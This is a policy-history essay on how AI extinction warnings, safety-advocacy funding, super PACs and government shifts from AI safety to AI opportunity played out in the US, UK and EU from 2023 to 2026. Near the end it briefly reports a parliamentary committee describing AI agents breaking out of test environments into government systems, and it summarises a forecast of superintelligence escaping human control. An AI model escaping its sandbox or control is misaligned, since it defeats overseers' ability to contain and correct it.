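Campaigners concerned about present harms did have some influence inside the summit. AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* reproduces a joint statement signed by a dozen of the people and organisations who took part. They asked governments to enforce existing laws first, and argued that this would also prepare society for later dangers. One signatory, Marietje Schaake, had chaired the roundtable on societal harms. Her group concluded that AI was an "existential threat" to democracy and civil rights, according to the summaries in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The group on loss of control concluded that current models did not pose an existential risk,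 though it discussed restricting or even pausing some development. According to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*, Jack Stilgoe, a professor who had criticised the focus on extinction, was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of risks in the summit's declaration.

The Bletchley summit is the clearest case of talk of extinction taking time and seats away from present harms, but it lasted only two days, and some British politicians soon objected to that focus. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee said in February 2024 that fears about threats to human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

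### What happened when the talk of extinction faded

If talk of extinction had been holding back work on present harms, that work should have increased when officials talked less about extinction in 2025. There is little sign that it did in Washington. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI that January. Days later he signed another (Federal Register, 2025), directing his advisers to review every policy and regulation made under the old one, including those on civil rights and consumer protection. The administration also rescinded a memo on how agencies should manage the risks of their own AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, although its replacement kept some safeguards.

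The one notable advance came in May 2025, when Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Senators had introduced the bill in 2024, before officials changed the subject, so the change did little to help it pass.

Protections against present harms and against catastrophe were therefore weakened together, which suggests that both depended on officials' general willingness to regulate AI more than they competed with each other. This is weak evidence, though, because a new president changed much else at the same time. It also doesn't show what a government that cared about discrimination but had never heard of extinction risk would have done.

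### Which parts of the argument remain untested?

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument as formal premises. The main one is that talk of existential risk has four effects. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether the talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

| Claimed effect | What Swoboda and colleagues concluded | What still needs testing |
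|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. | Would investors have spent less without the warnings? |
| Executives dominate policy discussions and promote self-regulation | They are prominent, but executives in other industries have been too. | Did the warnings get them more meetings with officials? |
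| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | There is limited evidence that they do. | What did they raise with officials in private? |
| Politicians write bills about future AI | Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. | Would there have been more bills on present harms otherwise? |

The argument needs a second premise, that these effects would distract people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention and money are not always zero-sum, but accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, people worried about current AI might prioritize removing bias from training data, which would do little to reduce the risk of extinction. The size of such trade-offs is also an empirical question and may vary between institutions, since it is easier to increase a budget than to add time to a legislature's calendar.

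They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. That is fair, but much of their case is that nobody has produced evidence of distraction, and few people have looked for it. Newsom's decisions show that one governor was not distracted, but not how often other officials were. One of the paper's contributors, Risto Uuk, also worked for the Future of Life Institute, whose letter Gebru had criticised.

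Leach's study of Senate hearings did not measure whether attention to one kind of risk displaced attention to another. A better test would compare hearings, bills, agency staff and regulators' budgets, by subject, before and after the spring of 2023. It would also need to compare these changes with those in places where officials heard much less about extinction, because ChatGPT had made officials everywhere more interested in AI only a few months earlier.

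## Did safety-advocacy groups, rather than companies, alarm officials?

Researchers, donors and think tanks worried about existential risk, as well as companies, told officials that AI might cause human extinction. Some of them began doing so before OpenAI existed. If these groups were the source of officials' fear, critics are wrong to blame companies for it.

Much of the groups' money came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that uses data to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is one of the best ways to do that.

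### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022 with nearly $3 million set aside for the first fellows. The three senators leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or on defences against dangerous pathogens. Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired Altman's first hearing and was now proposing to license developers, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

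Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, but that applicants did not need any particular worldview. Some fellows also had little to do with AI rules. The one on the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on a law about computer chips and scientific research.

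The fellows had access, but it is harder to show that they changed any senator's mind. A senator who already worries about AI is more likely to want a specialist on the staff, so the alarm may have come before some of the fellows did. Fellows could also make an office less dependent on companies. Zwetsloot said Congress needed its own experts partly so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower it. Critics replied that experts with other worries had no funding on the same scale. One person quoted in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* called the funding for AI fellows "overwhelmingly lopsided".

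### RAND and the White House

The evidence of influence is better for RAND, one of America's oldest think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI. It gave another $10.5 million for RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, to spend as he chose. According to Open Philanthropy, he divided this second gift among a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund, so not all of it paid for work on AI.

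On 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked in the Biden White House, emailed several policy groups a detailed plan for licensing AI developers. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Altman proposed licensing to the Senate almost four weeks later, so staff for some of the senators who praised his offer may already have known the idea. Alstott asked the recipients to keep the plan and his name off the public internet. RAND said this was because he had not finished it.

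Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee that September about existential risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said that Alstott and other witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Few officials have reacted so strongly in public to a warning from outside the companies, though "underscored" suggests that Romney was already frightened before the hearing.

RAND also helped with President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role* (2023), which summarizes a second Politico investigation, describes RAND researchers as "a driving force" behind the requirement that developers report on their models. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees technology, demanded an explanation in a letter to Matheny that the committee published (2024). Cruz wrote that the order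 contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress six weeks earlier.

Cruz was hostile to the order, which he described as a plan for censorship, and he wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. But RAND accepted that it had made initial recommendations for some provisions, though it told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in writing the order. It also said that its rules stop donors from influencing its analysis. An AI researcher quoted by Liberty Nation thought RAND had still gone too far and become an "influence operation" by supplying the first draft of key ideas instead of helping the White House with its own.

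People can help write an order without having alarmed the president who signs it. Matheny and Alstott had both worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, so the administration may just have been consulting former colleagues who agreed with it.

Recruitment may explain officials' alarm better than persuasion does, because an official who already held a view when appointed did not need a company or a campaigner to supply it. Matheny was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he hired Ben Buchanan from the same centre while working at the White House. Buchanan, who later became Biden's AI adviser, has denied that company hype shaped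 his expectations. He told the newspaper that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The grants don't show where his views came from, because donors often fund people who already agree with them.

### Sunak's change of mind

The British government changed its position within months. Its March 2023 white paper on AI said little about existential risks, which the government considered unlikely. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) reported that the government still preferred light regulation at the end of May. By October, Rishi Sunak was warning that humanity could lose control of AI completely and that a superintelligence might cause extinction, according to *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023).

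Some people around Sunak had held these fears for longer. Ian Hogarth, an investor, wrote an article in April about the race to build "God-like AI" and became chair of the government's AI taskforce in June. Donors from the effective altruism movement supported three of the four partner organisations the taskforce announced that summer. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparations for the Bletchley summit, told an effective altruism conference that people who cared about AI safety should consider joining the government. He added that talk of the apocalypse was not usually a good way to persuade policymakers. The government denied that the movement was steering its policy and said Clifford was not a core member.

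Sunak was hearing from companies at the same time. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind met him in Downing Street that May, according to *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025). Hassabis also briefed him that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, the New Statesman (2026) reported. Hogarth, one of the advisers, had invested in Anthropic.

Campaigners may not have alarmed officials on their own. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who belongs to the movement, pointed out that think tanks had been lobbying the government about existential risks for years, and he wasn't sure they had got any better at it. If their message and skill stayed the same while the government's response changed, something else must have helped. ChatGPT is an obvious candidate, and so are executives who had begun to give the same warning.

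### Letters, reports and forecasts

Several texts that alarmed people about AI can be traced from their writers to officials. All had some connection with companies, but none came from a company acting alone.

| Text | Who produced it | Connection with AI companies | Sign that it reached officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | It was a request for companies to stop training stronger models for six months | Altman discussed a pause with senators in May |
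| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Executives signed it alongside academics | Von der Leyen quoted it in September |
| Gladstone AI report, March 2024 | A consultancy | Its writers interviewed company staff | The State Department commissioned it |
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI had recently fired him | A commission advising Congress proposed a crash AGI programme that November |
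| "AI 2027", April 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI | Vice President JD Vance said he had read it |

The pause letter is the best example of alarm that the leading companies did not want. Altman told senators that he opposed a pause, and a company trying to sell more AI had little reason to want one. One prominent signatory, though, Elon Musk, launched a competitor to OpenAI a few months later.

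The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group that had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, wrote the one-sentence extinction statement, and the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed it. It had more than 350 signatories within a day or so. Policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced his summit in June, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). The reporter was probably exaggerating, but the statement was only days old at the time. Officials might have dismissed it as marketing if academics had not signed it too, and without the executives it would have looked more like the pause letter, which had not changed British policy in the two months since its publication.

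The Gladstone report doesn't fully fit either explanation. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who wrote it, said in their second report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, that conversations with friends at OpenAI had helped convince them in 2020 to work on AI and national security. For the first report, they spoke to employees of the leading developers, some of whom said that executives had dismissed their worries about security. A former researcher told them that companies were trying to stop technical staff from talking to the government. The State Department therefore received alarming information from inside the companies that executives might have preferred to keep private.

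Aschenbrenner also wrote as a former OpenAI insider who had criticised the company's security in an internal memo. His essay argued that trends in computing power and algorithms could produce superintelligence before the end of the decade, and that the government would eventually take much more control of the research. The commission's proposal came five months later and was similar in spirit, but the idea was older than his essay, so he may not have inspired it.

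*Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (Douthat, 2025) summarised the forecast by Kokotajlo and his colleagues: an "intelligence explosion" within about two years, followed by superintelligence that either stays under human control or escapes it. When Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome that May, Vance mentioned having read the forecast, which was one of the most frightening available, but it had not alarmed him about jobs. Asked how people would cope with becoming obsolete, he replied that technology usually makes workers more productive and gave bank tellers as an example. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* pointed out that the number of bank tellers has fallen by about half since 2007.

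### Why it is hard to separate the groups from the companies

The groups and the companies had funders and people in common. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the foundation's $10.5 million gift to RAND, was also on Anthropic's board. Matheny, who decided how to spend that gift, became a trustee of a body that helps oversee Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario.

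The people involved denied that they stood to gain. Open Philanthropy described the OpenAI money as a grant for safety work, not an investment, and said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy, and in 2025 transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

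These answers are a reasonable defence against the charge of greed, but they don't show that the warnings were independent. A developer, a think tank and a congressional fellow may all have learned the argument from the same small group of people. Some of the official papers also had mixed origins. In the summer of 2023 a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, briefed Downing Street on a paper about regulating the most powerful models. The paper's co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

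The groups may also have influenced the companies, since people such as Amodei were worried about superintelligence before they founded or joined AI companies. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) interviewed Brendan Bordelon, who wrote Politico's investigations. Bordelon rejected a simple choice between idealism and lobbying, and said that even critics thought most of these people sincerely believed in the risk. He worried more that the money was creating an echo chamber, because think tanks that might want a grant were reluctant to say on the record that the evidence was weak.

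### Bills that divided them

Disagreements between the groups and the companies are one way to tell them apart. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said many of its grantees supported strong regulation despite industry objections. He also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic but not startups.

The debate over licensing partly supports his view. Several researchers at organisations funded by Open Philanthropy promoted licensing in 2023, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it that June because it "looks like picking winners". Altman supported it, so the groups agreed with OpenAI and disagreed with Anthropic. Critics such as Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, gave more weight to the agreement than to the disagreement, because they expected licensing to entrench the largest companies.

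Advocacy groups and companies split more clearly over state bills. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, which California's legislature passed although OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. New York later enacted the RAISE Act, and a political group with donors from OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz then spent millions against Alex Bores, one of the legislators behind it. If lawmakers' fears had come only from companies, bills that most of the companies disliked probably wouldn't have got so far. Advocates seem to have had some influence of their own, although legislators could also have been responding to voters or the news.

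Andrea Miotti, who feared human extinction from AI, complained in 2023 that these groups, part of the effective altruism movement, had become subservient to AI developers by mixing with them. Miotti worked at the safety company Conjecture at the time.

### The money on the other side

Investors and companies were also paying people to tell officials that the danger was exaggerated. Some of this came from trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress, which compared SB 1047 to science fiction. Much more money followed in August 2025, when Leading the Future started with about $100 million. It is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on American elections but can't give it to candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors, according to Stan (2026), in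 *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

The network wanted light regulation and a single national framework that would override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry argued 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China. Nathan Leamer, who runs the allied advocacy group Build American AI, complained of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism" that did not care if America fell behind.

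Leamer's side also said that it was badly outspent. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes, and calls deceptive, a New York Post article that put spending by Moskovitz's network of donors at $5.9 billion. Moskovitz's foundation also funds causes such as global health, so its total giving would be a poor measure of its spending on AI policy.

Both sides had super PACs by 2026. Public First, which wanted stronger safeguards, launched a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money did not go to elections. Donors from rival developers were therefore funding both campaigns, which makes it even less plausible to treat "companies" and "safety advocates" as opposing camps.

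*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, most of it before November. Their biggest fight was over Bores's June congressional primary. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. (Sledge's analysis of election filings gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million.) Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and did not think the danger was exaggerated either.

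It did worse in November. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Crypto and AI groups together spent $250 million on the elections, and by the next morning their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been called, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. AI groups account for only about a third of that money, so the result is better evidence about the two industries' shared strategy than about AI alone.

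This spending came too late to explain what officials believed in 2023. It may not have changed many beliefs in 2026 either, because a super PAC mainly shows legislators how supporting a bill could hurt them politically. A legislator who sees millions of dollars spent against Bores might drop an AI safety bill while remaining just as worried about AI. That threat looked weaker by October, when Altman said, a few weeks before the vote, that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

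## Why did officials move from AI safety to AI opportunity between 2023 and 2025?

Between 2023 and 2025, the governments in Washington, London and Brussels all came to talk less about catastrophe and more about growth, investment and winning a race, even though campaigners, developers and investors wanted different things from them. Officials expressed less urgency about AI's risks, but they had not decided that AI was weaker than they once thought, and they still treated its capabilities as urgent.

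### From Bletchley to Paris

Officials were already talking about AI's opportunities when they were most worried about its risks. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and said they were especially worried about hacking and biotechnology. But they opened the declaration with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

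By the time governments met in Paris in February 2025, the AI Safety Summit had become the AI Action Summit. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) called the rapid development of AI "a major paradigm shift", so participants still thought it was a very powerful technology. Sixty national governments signed, including China's, according to the Law Gazette, but Britain and the United States refused. A British spokesperson complained that the statement did not sufficiently address national security, while the United States gave no reason.

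Vice President JD Vance's speech was probably enough to cause the shift. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that no country would win at AI through "hand-wringing about safety", and he wanted power stations and chip factories instead. He compared AI to the steam engine, promised that America would build the most powerful systems, and said it would stop hostile governments from obtaining them.

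Vance rejected some of what executives had been forecasting, saying that AI would never replace human beings and that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers "really miss the point". It is hard to see how AI could matter as much as the steam engine without replacing any workers, since steam-powered looms put many hand weavers out of work.

### Trump's orders

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and signed its replacement three days later. Biden had wanted developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. Trump wrote in the replacement, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the right policies would "solidify our position" in the world and that AI systems must be free from "engineered social agendas". He accused Biden that December of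 trying to "paralyze this industry", and said American leadership in AI would bring "dominance across many domains", in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Biden had also wanted America to build quickly. On 14 January 2025, in his last week as president, he signed a separate order on the infrastructure America needed to compete in AI. Trump left this order in force until he revoked it in July, according to the legal database CounselStack. Both presidents therefore acted as if AI would matter a great deal to national power, and disagreed mainly about the danger.

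### Two renamed institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work "won't change".

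That was true of the most extreme risks. Ten days later, Kyle still told Parliament that danger might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). But when Rishi Sunak announced the institute in 2023, he had said it would also study social harms like bias and misinformation. The renaming therefore moved the institute away from present harms more than from existential risk. The AI Now Institute raised a different objection in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), citing the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of AI.

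The American institute changed more. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The complaint was odd, because the institute had tested only models that companies volunteered. CAISI would keep testing whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in rival countries' AI and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

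People disagreed about how much the change mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted a statement welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a pivot from long-term risk towards speed and competitiveness. The list of duties partly supports both views, but Lutnick's department also said CAISI would focus on "demonstrable" risks. Testers can demonstrate that a model helps with a cyberattack much more easily than they can demonstrate that people will lose control of a model nobody has built yet. The announcement did not mention loss of control.

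### Sunak and Starmer

Sunak gave his main speech on AI in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He called losing control of a superintelligence an unlikely but extreme case and told people not to lose sleep over it. But because so many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of these risks, he said, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act".

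British prime minister Rishi Sunak said plainly that AI companies' warnings had influenced him, which few heads of government have done. He had other reasons for concern too. The day he said this, he published an assessment of AI's risks by the British intelligence agencies and quoted the statement on extinction risk from AI, which many academics had signed. He also said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", so he believed their warnings but did not trust them to test their own products.

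Keir Starmer, who became prime minister when Labour won the July 2024 election, gave a very different speech on 13 January 2025. In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), he called AI "the global race of our lives" and asked whether Britain would be an "AI maker or AI taker". The BBC (2025) reported that he said the same day that a decade's worth of change was now likely to come in "four or maybe five" years.

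Starmer praised Sunak for creating the safety institute, promised to build on it, and did not say that Sunak had been wrong about the danger. He disagreed with Sunak about what the state should do for the economy. "We shouldn't just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market," he said. Their views on regulation were similar. Starmer wanted to understand AI before regulating it, and Sunak had asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand.

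Matt Clifford, the investor who had represented Sunak in preparations for Bletchley, wrote the plan that Starmer was launching. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published by Britain's technology department (DSIT), made 50 recommendations, including a twentyfold increase in public computing power for AI research by 2030. It also recommended expanding the safety institute and quickly clarifying how the government would regulate the most advanced models.

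Clifford expected AI to be "a dominant factor in economic performance and national security" by 2029 if progress continued at the rate of the previous five years. He based this on the computing power used to train leading models, which had grown 10,000-fold since 2019, or about 6.3-fold a year. A footnote on public computing gives an assumed growth rate of fourfold a year, which would be only about 1,000-fold over five years. Both rates are very fast, but Clifford did not explain how much computing power AI would need to become a dominant factor in national security.

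He called investing in AI an "asymmetric bet". If progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from using the AI it had, and if progress continued, a country without a stake in AI would lose influence over its own future. Sunak had used similar reasoning about safety when he argued that governments should prepare for the worst risks, though they were uncertain and unlikely, because the consequences would be so serious. Someone unsure about AI's future could accept both arguments, but the government gave more weight to the one for safety in 2023 and the one for investment in 2025.

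### Did the companies move first?

Judging by most of the dates, officials lost interest in AI's dangers before companies stopped warning about them, so the change in the companies' message probably did not cause the shift.

| Date | What officials did | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| May to November 2023 | Sunak warned of losing control of AI; governments signed the Bletchley Declaration | Altman asked the Senate for licensing; executives signed the extinction statement |
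| July 2024 | Kyle commissioned Clifford's plan | Labour won the British election; the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order |
| November 2024 | Biden was still in office | Trump won the American election |
| 13 January 2025 | Starmer launched Clifford's plan | |
| 20–23 January 2025 | Trump revoked Biden's order and replaced it | DeepSeek released the model that shook markets a week later |
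| 11–14 February 2025 | Vance spoke in Paris; Britain renamed its institute | Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity |
| 8 May 2025 | | Altman told the Senate that a heavy-handed approval process would be disastrous |
| 3 June 2025 | Lutnick announced CAISI | |

Altman turned against prior approval in his Senate testimony after Trump had revoked Biden's order and Vance had spoken in Paris, so OpenAI appears to have been adapting to a new government. It had opposed California's safety bill in August 2024, but it argued then that the federal government should handle the gravest risks. Anthropic did not soften its warnings. However, the testimony only shows when OpenAI's change became public, and Altman may have said something similar to officials in private months earlier.

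Other parts of the industry had dismissed the danger from the start. Vance told the Paris summit that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, leaders should ask whom the rules would benefit. Marc Andreessen had published much the same argument in June 2023, and Vance was a venture capitalist before he entered politics. Vance may have reached this view by himself, but the new administration did not need OpenAI or Anthropic to become less worried, because it could listen to investors who had never shared their fears.

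Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in March, Richards (2025) called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" after summits in Britain and South Korea that had focused on safety. The Chamber's approval shows that it wanted the change, but not that it caused it.

In Britain, companies had plenty of access to the government. Computing's *Kicking the can* cites a report in The Times that Kyle met executives from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in his first three months. But Starmer said he had asked Clifford for the review "within days of taking office", so the meetings are more likely to have influenced the plan's contents than the decision to produce it.

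Some of the plan's figures did come from industry. Clifford wrote that adopting AI could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030, about a seventh of the country's annual output at the time. His source was a report on Google's impact in Britain that the consultancy Public First wrote for Google. He cited "business leader interviews" for two claims about how much time AI saves workers. Estimates like these, from sources with a stake in AI, can inflate an official's expectations, although a government that wanted growth might well have adopted the plan with a smaller number in it.

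### Trump, China and growth

Trump's election is the obvious explanation for the change in Washington. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so on his first day. But the election cannot explain why Britain commissioned the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Kyle wrote in UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025) that he had commissioned it in July 2024, before the US election.

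Trump may still explain why Britain did not pass a law. Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025) reports rumours that even Sunak's government had been planning to legislate on the most advanced models before it lost office. Labour also planned to regulate AI, then put off its bill. Anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers were delaying it to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* says media reports also linked the delay to a wish to avoid American tariffs. Anonymous sources can have their own reasons for blaming Trump, but the timing is consistent with their account.

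This explanation accounts less well for the institute's new name, which was announced three days after Vance's speech. A government would struggle to rename an institute, set up a criminal misuse team and negotiate an agreement with Anthropic in that time. But ministers had known since November that Trump would return to office, and could have chosen the name with him in mind.

The European Commission also made this shift, but under the same president. Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in 2023 and promoted investment in 2025. In between, the EU's AI Act became law, so she could present safety as work already under way and turn to what Europe lacked. Starmer could do the same in Britain because Sunak had left him a working AI safety institute. Some of the shift may just have been officials moving on to the next item on their agenda.

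DeepSeek came too late to have started the shift from safety to opportunity. Its model unsettled markets in the last week of January 2025, after Starmer had launched his plan and Trump had replaced Biden's order. It may have influenced later policy, including CAISI's instructions to examine rival countries' AI. American fear of China is much older than DeepSeek and gave both parties a reason to want more data centres. British ministers were worried about competition from America as well as China. In his foreword to Clifford's plan, Kyle wrote that Britain risked falling behind advances made "in the USA and China".

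The government's wish for growth best explains Britain's plan. Labour had promised the fastest sustained growth in the G7, and Clifford described AI as potentially the government's "single biggest lever" for achieving its goals. Starmer announced £14 billion of private investment in data centres along with the plan. *Shifting the UK's AI Focus*, from the defence think tank RUSI, also describes a move from security to economic growth as the guiding principle.

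But Sunak wanted growth too, and Britain's economy was not booming in 2023. He promised almost a billion pounds for a supercomputer in the same speech that warned about superintelligence. The new government, however, made growth its central promise and believed the state should pursue it directly. That also gave ministers a reason to welcome optimistic forecasts from companies. The forecasts and the wish for growth may have reinforced each other, and their effects cannot be separated using the public record.

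### Two years without a disaster

Officials may also have become less worried because AI had not caused a disaster. This is hard to test because there is no event whose date can be compared with the dates of their speeches. Starmer did not cite the lack of a disaster, but he did say in January 2025 that public services too often missed a "massive opportunity" because they feared "a small risk".

The absence of an AI catastrophe by 2025 would have been a weak reason for officials to worry less. If an official in 2023 saw a hypothetical 10% chance of a catastrophe within ten years, spread evenly over the decade, then after two years without one the official should still put the chance for the remaining eight years at about 8%. The estimate should fall even less if the danger comes mainly from later, more capable models, as the Bletchley signatories feared.

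Britain's actions in 2026 suggest that visible incidents do matter. In early October the government was still struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). Later that month it proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) described AI agents breaking out of test environments and getting into government systems, and listed the lack of a legal power to access companies' models among the gaps in British safeguards. But the leading developers were also warning of danger again by that autumn, so the incidents alone may not have changed ministers' minds.

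## Did US policy follow what developers asked for?

Developers put many of their requests to the US government in writing, so the requests can be compared with later policy. Between 2023 and 2026 they got most of what they wanted on electricity, permits and government contracts. They got less on state laws, very little on copyright, and no promise to back their debts. No policy on chip exports could have satisfied both Anthropic, which wanted tighter controls, and Nvidia, which wanted looser ones.

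### The voluntary commitments of 2023

Altman asked senators in May 2023 for an agency that could license powerful models, but Congress did not create one. On 21 July the Biden White House instead announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test models for serious dangers before release, partly with outside testers, and to share information about risks with governments. They also promised to protect model weights from theft and to find ways to mark AI-generated content.

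Many of the promises covered only models more powerful than the best then available, and there was no specific penalty for breaking them. The companies said they meant to keep them until regulations covered much the same issues. OpenAI, at least, had publicly asked for something stricter, and the White House could not set up a licensing agency without Congress. These facts count against the possible criticism that the companies volunteered to avoid a law.

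Biden's executive order required developers to report their safety tests from October 2023 until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Testing was then voluntary again, and by that time OpenAI wanted it to stay voluntary.

### What developers asked Trump for

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what should go into an AI Action Plan. Officials had already hinted at the answers they wanted by saying the plan would "prevent unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

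OpenAI (2025) told the office that America's AI industry was approaching AGI and that its lead over China was "not wide and is narrowing". It used this to argue for lighter regulation, freer use of copyrighted material, and public support for data centres. It also listed three "scaling principles" about how fast AI improves and gets cheaper, without citing a source for any of them, and called the underlying laws "incredibly precise".

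Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) said that AI policy had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Few large developers have asked officials so plainly to worry less. Google also accepted that people could misuse AI and asked for work with national laboratories on biological and nuclear risks, so it did not dismiss the danger.

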